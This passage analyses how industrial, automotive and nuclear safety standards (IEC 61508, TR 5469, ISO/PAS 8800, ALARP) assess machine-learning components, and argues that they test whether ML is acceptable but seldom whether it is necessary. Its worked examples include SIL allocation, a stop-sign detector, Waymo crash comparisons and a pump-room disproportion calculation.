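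Suppose the maker of the press camera claims SIL 2 and the assessor decides that the AI entry applies. The maker could write that a light curtain stops the ram for metal sheets, that the camera does not, and that tests support the camera's reliability. The assessor could reply that muting the curtain would solve the problem, but the tables do not require anyone to raise this. At SIL 1, the target for the Fraunhofer person detector, the entry is neutral, so the maker would not need to give a rationale for choosing AI.

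The preference for simplicity is a better basis for a necessity test. The 61508 Association's checklist calls for evidence that the developer has minimised the safety-related part of the software and kept it "simple as far as practicable". Analog Devices gives excessive complexity as one of the main objections to AI. An assessor could argue that a neural network is not as simple as practicable if a lookup table would do. But this argument only compares one piece of software with another, after the project has already decided to use software.

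### Where alternatives come in earlier

The project team makes that decision in an earlier phase. The IET guide reproduces the IEC 61508 lifecycle, in which engineers analyse the hazards, set the overall safety requirements and then allocate them. Allocation divides the risk reduction between electronic safety systems and other measures, such as a relief valve or a blast wall.

The heated tank example, again with invented figures, shows how much this step can change. The demand rate is still 0.1 a year, and the company will tolerate 0.00002 dangerous events a year. An electronic function acting alone would need a PFD of 0.0002, which is SIL 3. If the company adds a mechanical relief valve that fails independently on 1 demand in 100, the electronic function needs a PFD of only 0.02, which is SIL 1. Two such valves would meet the target with no electronics at all, provided they failed independently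 of each other.

Allocation therefore affects how the AI entry applies. With one valve, the electronic function drops from a SIL at which AI is "not recommended" to one at which the entry is neutral. When a conventional measure provides most of the risk reduction, it is easier to use ML for the rest.

According to TR 5469, the IEC 61508 series recognises it as good practice to make the design inherently safe first, then add guards and protective devices, and then give information to users. This order of priority favours a stronger tank over any controller. But it doesn't help engineers choose between a light curtain and a camera, or between a pressure switch and a neural network, because all four are protective devices.

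### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, explains why TR 5469 exists. According to KAN, IEC 61508 contains no usable information on AI, so the ISO/IEC working group on AI wrote the report with experts from the IEC group responsible for the standard. It came out in January 2024 and contains guidance but no binding requirements.

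The report sorts AI along two axes. One is the technology class, which depends on how far engineers can assure the component:

- Class I: they can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

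The other axis is the usage level, which depends on what the AI does. Most of the examples below do not come from the report.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A camera that stops a press |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | Diagnosis of a failing sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates an interlock's logic |
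| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps to design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A monitor that changes how often an interlock has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A production planner on an isolated computer |

At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes. At levels A1 to C, the requirements depend on the class. Engineers can apply existing standards to Class I, but Class II needs an "appropriate set of requirements" that combines the ideas behind existing standards with extra measures. No suitable methods for Class III were known when the report came out. Systems at levels A1 to C may learn only during development, while those at level D may continue learning in use.

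The scheme gives less guidance than the number of levels suggests. Every Class II cell from A1 to C has the same entry, "appropriate set of requirements", so a developer still has to work out how the requirements for a camera that stops a press differ from those for a diagnostic aid.

The classes also depend on what engineers know, so a component can change class. If engineers can analyse and verify a network's learned parameters, they may be able to treat the model as Class I. They can also extract what the model has learned and write it as ordinary software, so the finished product contains no ML.

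### Placing a camera and a tank monitor

If the robot arm relies on the Fraunhofer camera for safety, the camera belongs at level A1. The code libraries beneath the network can be Class I, because engineers can review them in the usual way. The network cannot be Class I, because it has no exact specification. It is Class II if extra methods make it reliable enough. Pooling nine images does not establish this, because the calculation assumes that misses are independent, so the Class II classification remains unproven. If nobody can establish the necessary reliability, the network is Class III and has no known way to get approved at A1.

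If light barriers stayed in place and the camera only slowed the arm earlier, the camera would instead be at level C, because the barriers would still stop the arm if the camera missed someone.

The tank monitor also looks like a case for level C. TR 5469's example of that level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the monitor does. But a note restricts level C to techniques that clearly provide additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The monitor's test record was too short to show any benefit, so it is doubtful that the monitor meets the first condition. A monitor that uses a short decision tree might be Class I, and one that uses a neural network would probably be Class II.

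The second condition depends on the risk limit. If the backup interlock alone meets the limit, the monitor is optional. If the plant needs both to meet it, the monitor's failure is critical, and the company should arguably treat the monitor as part of the safety function, at level A1. A supplier who says the plant needs the ML is therefore also arguing for closer scrutiny of it.

### How TR 5469 handles assurance and choice

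To justify a Class II component, a developer works through three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from it (which includes training) and processing new inputs. At each stage, the developer picks desirable properties, breaks them into topics, chooses methods for each topic and derives acceptance criteria. For the camera, one property of the processing stage might be robustness, with poor lighting as a topic, tests on darkened images as the method and a maximum rate of missed people as the criterion.

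The report also recommends architectures that tolerate errors. A conventional backup can take over when a monitor detects trouble, a supervisor can keep the AI's outputs within safe limits, or several different networks can vote. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that if the supervisor's limits are too tight, the ML component behaves like the supervisor and the benefit of using ML disappears. This warning can help check whether ML is necessary. If the tank monitor may turn the heating down only when a fixed pressure rule would do the same, the company could install the rule instead.

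TR 5469 does not draw that conclusion. Its stated purpose is to help developers apply AI appropriately in safety functions, and it assumes that someone has already chosen AI. A system must achieve the same level of safety with or without AI, but this requirement tests whether the system is acceptable, not whether it needs AI. The report does advise developers to evaluate and document how interpretable a model is, partly to help them choose between models, but this compares one AI model with another.

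A comparison with conventional designs could still come in through the final acceptance argument, which has to fit a general rule for accepting risk. The report lists several. GAMAB, a French rule whose name means "globally at least as good", compares the new system with an existing one. Under ALARP, the question would be whether some other measure could reduce the risk further at reasonable cost. MEM, or minimum endogenous mortality, compares the added risk with a natural death rate and requires no alternative design. The developer might therefore have to consider alternatives under one rule but not another, and TR 5469 does not specify which rule applies.

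This omission could have consequences even though the report is only guidance. Ladkin points out that courts and other organisations use IEC documents as a guide to the state of professional practice, whether or not the documents are binding. A court that consulted TR 5469 would find a lot about how to test a neural network but very little about when to do without one.

### Ladkin's criticism

Peter Ladkin, who works at a German engineering firm, objects to how the report describes an AI system. The wording he quotes describes a model that contains knowledge about the application and an algorithm that queries the model like an oracle. The algorithm is much like ordinary software, so engineers can often handle it under IEC 61508.

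Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control. In 1989, a DC-10 airliner lost all its aerodynamic controls and its crew had to steer with engine thrust. NASA later flew an MD-11 in which, by Ladkin's account, a neural network translated the pilots' normal control inputs into changes of thrust and continued to learn in flight. This network is part of the controller, so a wrong command from it can cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address such controllers. He suggests describing models by whether they are precise or vague, whether they are accurate, and whether they are traceable, meaning that they can produce a chain of reasoning for their answers.

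Ladkin's quotations differ from the published text, and at one point he refers to a draft. The published version divides an AI system into a model, such as the structure of a network, and parameters, which are the numbers that training sets. A neural flight controller fits this description well enough. The published passage also omits the statement that the algorithm plays no functional safety role, which Ladkin had singled out. The new wording therefore addresses much of his objection to the architecture. His conclusion still holds for controllers that learn in flight, because the classification allows only offline learning at every level where the AI can affect safety.

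Ladkin's alternative is also about assurance. He proposes that engineers identify which queries could contribute to a hazard and check whether the model answers them accurately. This is a sensible way to assess a model, but it wouldn't show whether a simpler device could do the same job.

### Assurance cases in place of SIL rules

ExamAI, a German research project on testing and auditing AI, proposed replacing the SIL rules with assurance cases, which work like safety cases. The developer would argue from evidence about the particular system instead of working through a list of techniques for its SIL. TR 5469 already mentions an assurance case as one way to present the acceptance argument.

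The idea suits ML because many of the listed techniques are meant for code written by a person. The drawback is that an assessor can see at once when something is missing from a list, but may overlook a gap in a well-written argument, such as the one in the nine-image calculation. One compromise would be to keep the numerical SIL targets and drop only the lists of techniques.

Under the ExamAI proposal, the developer would still have to show that the system is safe, but the "not recommended" grade for AI and its rationale would disappear. An assurance case could include the claim that no conventional alternative would do, and assessors could examine that claim like any other. Developers would have little reason to include it unless a regulator or assessor insisted.

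### TS 22440 and the third edition

In September 2023, ISO and IEC approved work on TS 22440, a follow-up to TR 5469. The IET says TS 22440 is meant to turn the report into preliminary requirements, and in 2024 it gave 2026 as the planned publication date. Part 3 was at committee draft in April 2026, a stage at which national bodies comment on the text. Carmakers have a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

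Developers can currently treat TR 5469 as advice, but anyone who claimed to follow TS 22440 would have to show that they had met its requirements for assuring the AI. They would not have to show that the AI is needed unless the drafters add a requirement to do so, which TR 5469 lacks.

The third edition of IEC 61508 could matter more, because the entry on AI is in the standard itself. While TR 5469 was being prepared, KAN reported that the revision made no provision for AI. By 2024 this had begun to change, and TR 5469 lists the entry as under review for future editions, in line with the work of the ISO/IEC group on AI.

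If the revisers delete the entry, developers will no longer have to give a rationale for choosing AI, though they will still have to justify departures from the other rows. If the revisers rewrite it to cover ML, as the railway standard does, many more developers will have to explain their choice, but they will still have to show only that the technique is suitable. To create a necessity test, the revisers would have to require developers to name the conventional alternatives in the rationale and explain why each one is inadequate.

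## Road vehicle standards: ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

The road vehicle standards ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 all aim for the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This is an acceptability test, so a design with acceptable risk passes even if a simpler one would have been safer.

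The carmaker uses traffic statistics to turn the goal into an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre. ISO also lists ALARP as a possible criterion, so the choice of criterion affects whether the carmaker has to consider alternatives, as it does with TR 5469.

### What each standard covers

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars and covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. It assumes the function would be safe if everything worked as specified. ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough. In one of its examples, a car on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. ISO notes that such problems are particularly relevant to machine learning.

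ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), the trained model in a system comes under ISO/PAS 8800, while ordinary code that prepares its inputs stays under ISO 26262.

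ISO 26262 grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The grade depends on the severity of the harm (S1 to S3), how often the situation arises (E1 to E4) and how hard it is for the driver to control (C1 to C3). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full table for combining these ratings, which amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals are labelled "quality management", which means that ISO 26262 adds no special safety requirements.

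A hazard that scores too low for an ASIL can still require a risk assessment under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm give the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while they keep watching the road. A trained perception system checks that the car is on a suitable road. If the feature switches on elsewhere, the hazard scores S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, so it gets no ASIL. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk because the severity and controllability scores are both above zero.

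### From hazard to release under ISO 21448

Under ISO 21448, engineers specify the function, identify its hazards and set the acceptance criterion. One hazard of the hands-off feature is that the car leaves its lane and hits something. The engineers then look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness in the function. Here the triggering condition is an ordinary road that resembles a motorway and runs close to one. The car misidentifies the road as the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts.

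If the risk is too high, the engineers modify the function. They can improve the system, restrict when it operates, hand control back to the driver or guard against misuse. Abbaspour and colleagues require the car to check its location with GPS, cameras and radar. The car must alert the driver and slow down if its confidence that it is on a suitable road falls below 0.80.

Engineers first test known dangerous scenarios and then search for unknown ones. If the measured risk exceeds the criterion, they might raise the confidence threshold to 0.85 and test again. The process leads to a recommendation on release, and monitoring continues once the cars are on the road.

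In the paper's example, one requirement allows one false classification of the road in ten hours of driving, which at 100 km/h is one every 1,000 km. The criterion is at most one undesired event per million kilometres, so the engineers must show that no more than one false classification in a thousand leads to such an event. By the 3/p rule, showing directly that the car meets the criterion would take about 3 million km of driving without an event.

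This process can force a carmaker to restrict or drop a function. If the perception system cannot reliably distinguish the two roads, the carmaker could block the feature near motorways that have a similar road alongside. If no modification brings the risk within the criterion, the engineers have no basis for recommending release.

But engineers never have to show that the function needed ML. A stored map with a wide safety margin might keep the feature off unsuitable roads without a trained model, though it would also rule out some stretches where the feature would be safe. Engineers might turn to the map if the trained system failed its tests, but nobody has to consider it if the system passes.

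### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the standard for the British Standards Institution. His example is a component that finds stop signs in camera images. Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, so the case starts with safety requirements that engineers have derived for the whole vehicle. The component must:

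- detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames
- rarely report a sign that isn't there, because a needless stop can cause a rear-end collision
- place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position

The developers turn these three requirements into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The model has to reach it across a stated range of rain, fog, glare, lighting, damage and obstruction. A model with few false detections might reach 0.90 while missing too many signs, so Hawkins expects the developers to justify that 0.90 satisfies all three requirements.

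The training data are about 52,000 images from German roads, although the car is meant for Britain. The developers remove signs that British roads don't have and add synthetic images to make up for a shortage of images showing heavy rain. They start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, train many candidate models, and pick the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections.

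People who were not involved in development then build a separate set of test images, including difficult combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. If thicker fog is likely, the developers may have to ask the vehicle's designers to limit the conditions in which the vehicle drives. Hawkins wants the model to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, but the test he reports compares it only with the 0.90 target.

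### What the developer has to justify

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify their choice of AI technology. One objective of its design phase, as Hawkins restates it, is to "select and justify appropriate AI technologies". To meet the corresponding requirement, developers must justify that the chosen technologies are "capable of fulfilling the AI safety requirements", so they do not have to show that a simpler design would be inadequate.

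In the stop-sign case, the developers choose YOLO ("you only look once"), a type of detector that has already worked in autonomous driving. That helps show whether the detector is capable, but a necessity test would require much more. Regulations fix what a British stop sign looks like, so a fixed-rule detector might recognise it, and signs rarely move, so a carmaker could record them on a map. A map would miss a newly installed sign, and a fixed-rule detector might fail when a branch covers half the sign, so ML may well be the better choice. Hawkins mentions GPS location as a possible aid to the detector, but the case doesn't compare the detector with a map.

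The battery system that Skoglund and colleagues examine is an even better candidate for a necessity test. It estimates how much charge an electric car's battery holds. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, to a runaway rise in temperature. The traditional method counts the charge that enters and leaves, measures the voltage at rest and applies a physical model of the battery. AI estimators have become popular because batteries are complex and hard to model.

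Skoglund and colleagues add a simple non-AI monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates. They note that if the monitor cannot catch every kind of failure, the AI component remains partly responsible for safety. Their list of AI-specific matters for an assessor includes training data quality and fault detection, but not whether the traditional estimator would have been accurate enough.

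The developer's justification becomes part of the system's safety case, which the standard calls an assurance argument. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on evaluating that argument, and Skoglund and colleagues describe how an independent assessor could do it. Under the requirement to show capability, the assessor could reject a detector because it fails in fog, but not because a map would be enough.

Like TR 5469, ISO/PAS 8800 applies after someone has decided to use AI. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that the standard also assumes someone has converted the risk limit for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. The paper argues that this assumption fails for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large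 language models in vehicles, so even the models' capability could be difficult to justify.

### The missing specification

The strongest argument that driving needs ML is that nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) illustrates this with partial specifications. A standing figure with two arms, two legs, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this description leaves out someone who has lost an arm. A height limit of 8 feet excludes some objects but not a dustbin. More detailed rules do not help, because the computer receives only pixels, and "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". People seem to rely partly on examples to recognise such categories, which suggests that a machine may have to as well.

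The missing specification also makes assurance harder, as it did for the factory person detector. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much harder by scoring the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. Without a specification, only about half of each group could still be used, even if engineers could understand the model. With a specification but a model that nobody could interpret, 97% of the testing methods could still be used, but only 26% of the verification methods. A neural pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable model, so presumably fewer methods can be used for it than in either case. The argument therefore supports the claim that a pedestrian detector needs ML, but it doesn't show that the detector is safe enough.

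*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), written when carmakers had only the first edition of the standard, found that about 40% of its techniques for individual software units did not apply to ML at all. The paper recommended that the standard require conventional programming for any function that engineers could fully specify, and that engineers use ML for functions such as perception.

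They also wanted to confine ML to components within a conventional software architecture. The alternative is an end-to-end system, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Engineers cannot divide such a network into stable parts and check each one, because retraining may rearrange its internal structure. End-to-end systems can also need far more training data.

In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki proposed making the advice about conventional programming a requirement, which they called a decision gate. Developers would have to assess whether a safety requirement needed ML or whether a programmed component would be acceptable, and use the programmed component if it was. ML would be allowed for "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" but not for "Detect obstacles within 10 metres", because conventional signal processing can detect obstacles with radar or lidar, which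 measures distance with laser light.

This is a real necessity test, and it also checks how the developer words the purpose. Avoiding every obstacle includes avoiding every pedestrian, so the developer should consider whether that broader requirement would be enough. Salay and Czarnecki accept that it would not be if the car had to hit one of two obstacles and needed to know which was a person.

A more common reason arises in ordinary traffic, where a car has to distinguish a person at the kerb, who might step into the road, from a lamp post. A car that treated them alike would either crawl past lamp posts or drive too fast past people. The gate also compares only two kinds of software and leaves out options such as a lower speed or a separate lane. But it would put the burden of proof on the developer before anyone had built the ML component, when changing the design is cheapest. ISO/PAS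 8800, published six years later, required developers to show capability instead.

### Positive risk balance and the cost of waiting

ISO 21448 allows several principles for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues list ALARP, GAMAB and MEM, which TR 5469 also includes, and add positive risk balance. Under this principle, the safety benefits of automated driving, usually measured against human driving, must outweigh any new risks it creates. If a fleet prevented 100 injuries and caused 20 that human drivers would have avoided, the balance would be positive. This is a net-benefit test within a standard whose overall goal is acceptable risk. The total doesn't show whether some groups are worse off, for example if passengers gained and cyclists lost.

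The same comparison supports an argument against delay. If automated cars are already safer than human drivers, waiting until they are nearly perfect allows crashes they would have prevented. *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement by the Governors Highway Safety Association, makes this argument. The association's chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, complains that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record.

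Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, estimated that its cars prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days when they were driving just over 4 million miles a week. On that estimate, a year without them would mean about 46 more such crashes.

The argument is strong for a fleet with a good record, but much weaker for a new system. If the new system crashed 10% more often than human drivers, early deployment would add crashes, and people might not find out until many had been hurt. A necessity test also need not delay deployment much. Engineers could compare a trained detector with a map during design, while cars that already had a good record stayed on the road.

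### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles for useful comparisons. *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, examined Waymo's driverless cars in four cities. Waymo's own figures, published in September 2026, cover five metropolitan areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an earlier comparison based on insurance claims.

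| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result against human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS | about 50 million | 68% fewer crashes that people would typically report to the police |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | over 270 million | 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims |

The IIHS result is based on 64 driverless crashes, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, by TechSpot (2026), reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Accounting only for chance, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.99 to 1.63. The true reduction is therefore probably between 60% and 76%, if the two sets of data are comparable. Results varied by city, from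 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. Austin had 4% more, but the sample there was small.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits that the researchers acknowledged. During the study, Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Driverless cars also often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to injure. IIHS states that its results apply only to the vehicles it studied, so they can't show that another company's cars are safe.

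Serious crashes matter most and are the hardest to measure. In figures up to March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. This implies about 3 crashes where the human benchmark predicted 50. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 82% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right. This is still a large improvement, but fatal crashes are rarer, so the interval for them alone would be wider.

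The reductions in the insurance study changed little when the researchers compared Waymo with a stronger baseline, newer human-driven cars with modern driver assistance. They were still 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

### Why beating human drivers does not show that ML was needed

The crash studies compare a whole driverless car with a human driver. The car has trained components, but it also has several kinds of sensors, and Quartz (2026) reports that it drives only on urban roads the company has already mapped. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the president of IIHS notes that human drivers can be impaired or drowsy. Any automated controller would avoid those problems, whether or not it learned from data.

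The size of the benefit also differs between types of crash. IIHS found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers. A car can keep a safe distance largely by using radar and fixed rules, so some of this reduction might have been possible without ML. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier study of 56.7 million Waymo miles in which crashes between vehicles at intersections fell most. Avoiding these crashes probably depends more on trained perception, because the car has to recognise other road users and predict what they will do. But the crash totals don't show how much each component contributed.

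To find out whether the car needs a particular ML component, engineers would have to compare it with the same car using a conventional alternative. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles, a car with a trained stop-sign detector has 1.3, and the same car with a stop-sign map instead has 1.2 (invented figures). The detector fails the necessity test because the map does slightly better, even though the car with the detector crashes far less often than human drivers. The pedestrian detector in the same car might pass, since a version without ML would probably stop for far too many objects or miss too many people.

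## Nuclear and industrial operators: showing that a simpler option will not do

ISO 21448 lets a carmaker choose ALARP from a list of criteria, but British employers have to meet it by law. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires them to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), which the nuclear industry and its regulators helped to write, treats that phrase and ALARP as interchangeable. ALARP comes closer to a necessity test than the standards for factories and cars do, because it involves comparing options and employers have to prove that they did enough.

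### Comparing options under ALARP

A company that applies ALARP lists the ways it could control a risk, then estimates how much each would reduce the risk and how much money, time and trouble each would take. It must adopt the safer option unless that burden would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This test deliberately favours safety, because a measure is still compulsory when its burden somewhat exceeds its benefit. But the UK government stresses that ALARP does not mean eliminating risk regardless of the burden.

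An acceptability test also applies. HSE's 1988 framework divides risks into intolerable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A company can't use a cost calculation to defend an intolerable risk.

Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, an employer accused of breaking this duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. An employer that never compared its ML design with a simpler one will struggle to prove that the simpler one was impracticable.

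The Act does not mention gross disproportion. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) traces the term to case law and notes that the law does not define it. Judges have also disagreed about it. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, by the British law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the Supreme Court's description of the test in *Quantum v Baker* as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". On that view, the employer still bears the burden of proof, but only has to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable.

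### A disproportion calculation

Suppose toxic gas could leak into a pump room while a worker is inside. Workers now follow a procedure that uses a hand-held meter. The company could instead install fixed detectors that sound an alarm at a set concentration, or an ML system that predicts leaks from sound and pressure readings.

| Option | Expected deaths a year | Added cost over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
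| Present procedure | 0.004 | none |
| Fixed detectors | 0.001 | £200,000 |
| ML system | 0.0008 | £350,000 |

The company values preventing a death at £2 million and treats a cost as grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the benefit. Over 20 years, the fixed detectors would prevent 0.06 deaths, a benefit of £120,000. They cost about 1.7 times that, so they would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP requires them. The ML system would prevent a further 0.004 deaths, a benefit of £8,000, for an extra £150,000. That is almost 19 times the benefit, so the company does not have to buy it.

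The result changes if someone leaves the fixed detectors off the list. Compared with the present procedure, the ML system prevents 0.064 deaths, worth £128,000, and costs 2.7 times that amount. ALARP would then seem to require the ML system.

ALARP is still weaker than a strict necessity test, which would not allow ML where a simpler design would be safer. Suppose another supplier offers a basic ML system for £100,000 that leaves 0.0015 deaths a year. The simpler fixed detectors would prevent another 0.01 deaths over 20 years, worth £20,000, but they cost £100,000 more. Since the extra cost is five times the benefit, the company could choose the ML system under ALARP.

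Companies often don't need such a calculation because, according to the UK government, in most cases they meet the duty by applying established good practice. If fixed detectors are standard in pump rooms, an inspector will expect to see them, even if a calculation favours a cheaper ML system. For now, this favours conventional designs. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes good practice for AI in the nuclear sector as still emerging and not yet validated by extensive use.

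The disproportion threshold may also change. In November 2025, an independent taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. The UK government accepted the principle of all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations, though Minhinick (2026) notes in *Building our nuclear nation* that it will not carry out all of them exactly as proposed. On gross disproportion, it planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, after a consultation due by summer 2026.

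The government complains that the nuclear industry and its regulators have become too cautious. It cites a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 a year from all sources. Loosening the test would give the company less reason to adopt any safer technology, with or without ML. If the pump room's threshold fell from three times the benefit to one, for example, it would no longer have to fit the fixed detectors.

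### Three nuclear regulators on simplicity

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) published a joint paper on AI. *Considerations for developing artificial intelligence systems in nuclear applications* restates a principle from engineering standards that technology should be as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyse how it fails and few types of failure remain unknown. AI may therefore be the wrong choice, because it "could unnecessarily complicate an otherwise straightforward system".

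The paper sorts uses of AI by how independently the AI acts and how severe its failure would be. If an AI tool helps design a safety system, engineers have time to check its output before anyone relies on it. If an AI algorithm controls or protects a reactor, there may be no time to check, so either the AI must work or something more robust must make up for its failure. The regulators expect some uses to be very hard to justify because the consequences of failure are so serious.

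Even a tool with no safety role can add risk. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system studies maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends dropping some of the work. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns. Each one can trigger a reactor shutdown, which puts an extra demand on the reactor's safety systems. The operator should count those demands when it compares the tool with the existing maintenance schedule.

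The regulators also suggest pairing AI with the simplest possible technology to stop unknown AI failures from causing harm. This leaves open whether the simple technology would be enough by itself, a question that also applies to the conventional motion detector that backs up the Fraunhofer camera.

The paper has no legal force. According to its disclaimer, it represents neither requirements nor guidance from any of the three regulators, and if one of them accepts a use of AI, the others need not. A British operator is still bound by ALARP, under which an inspector can ask why the operator passed over a simpler and safer option.

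### Adelard on reliability

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains how an operator might answer that inspector. Adelard, a safety consultancy, wrote the report as research commissioned by ONR, so it does not set ONR's policy. It concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, whether measured in failures per year or per demand. It describes the difficulties of defining and testing for correct behaviour as "effectively insurmountable" with today's technology for all but the simplest applications.

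Part of the problem is that testers cannot safely infer how a trained model will behave on inputs that fall between the ones they tested. With conventional software, they test the boundary values, such as the pressure at which a switch should operate, because the behaviour in between is predictable. A trained model can fail far from any boundary that a tester would think to check.

ALARP applies to the risk of the whole system, so Adelard does not conclude that operators should avoid AI. An operator could argue that an AI failure would do no harm, that other equipment or people would stop the harm, or that the AI prevents greater risks than it creates.

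Showing that an AI component's failure would do no harm establishes that the risk is tolerable, but the operator must also show that the AI is preferable to a conventional component. Adelard points out that if an AI controller can choose only settings that engineers have shown to be safe, a random number generator restricted to the same settings would be just as safe. This objection could apply to many proposals. Adelard adds that an operator may need to justify preferring AI even when the system has no safety role.

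This is close to a necessity test, but "preferable" is a lower standard than "necessary". A controller that was slightly safer than a conventional one at a similar cost would be preferable even if the conventional one was adequate.

### New functions, better performance and automation

What an operator has to show depends on what the AI is for. Adelard separates AI that performs a new function, AI that does an existing job better, and AI that takes over a person's work.

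A new function is one that neither conventional software nor people could practicably perform, such as predicting equipment failures from very large sets of data. The operator has no conventional alternative to rule out, so it can easily show that AI is necessary. Assuring the function is harder, because it fails whenever the AI fails, and people may have no independent way to tell that an output is wrong. The operator may therefore have to restrict the AI to a known set of safe outputs.

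The case for machine learning is easier to make if an answer is hard to find but easy to check. An AI tool could propose hundreds of poor designs for a component and still be useful if conventional software can reliably pick out a good one.

When AI is meant to do an existing job better, a conventional alternative already exists. If that alternative can be shown to do the job adequately and reliably, Adelard expects it may be hard to show that an AI system reduces risks ALARP. A marginal gain on some inputs is unlikely to be enough, particularly if the AI can fail in new ways. An AI system that detects faults earlier could lose that advantage if it also causes needless shutdowns.

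In the pump room, the ML system's claimed advantage over the fixed detectors is 0.0002 fewer deaths a year, or one fewer every 5,000 years. No practical trial could confirm a difference that small, and a slight error in the estimate could mean that the ML system is more dangerous than the detectors.

An adequate conventional system can also help the case for AI by serving as its backup, though the operator then has to pay for both.

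Automation can be justified even if the AI is no better at the job than a person, because it may keep that person away from radiation. But the operator has to work out what happens when the AI fails and how people would recover. As an invented example, if each manual job exposes a worker to 0.1 millisieverts and freeing a stuck robot exposes someone to 5 millisieverts, the robot reduces the total dose only if it gets stuck less than once in 50 jobs. Adelard considers a justification infeasible if failure or recovery is far more hazardous than the original task.

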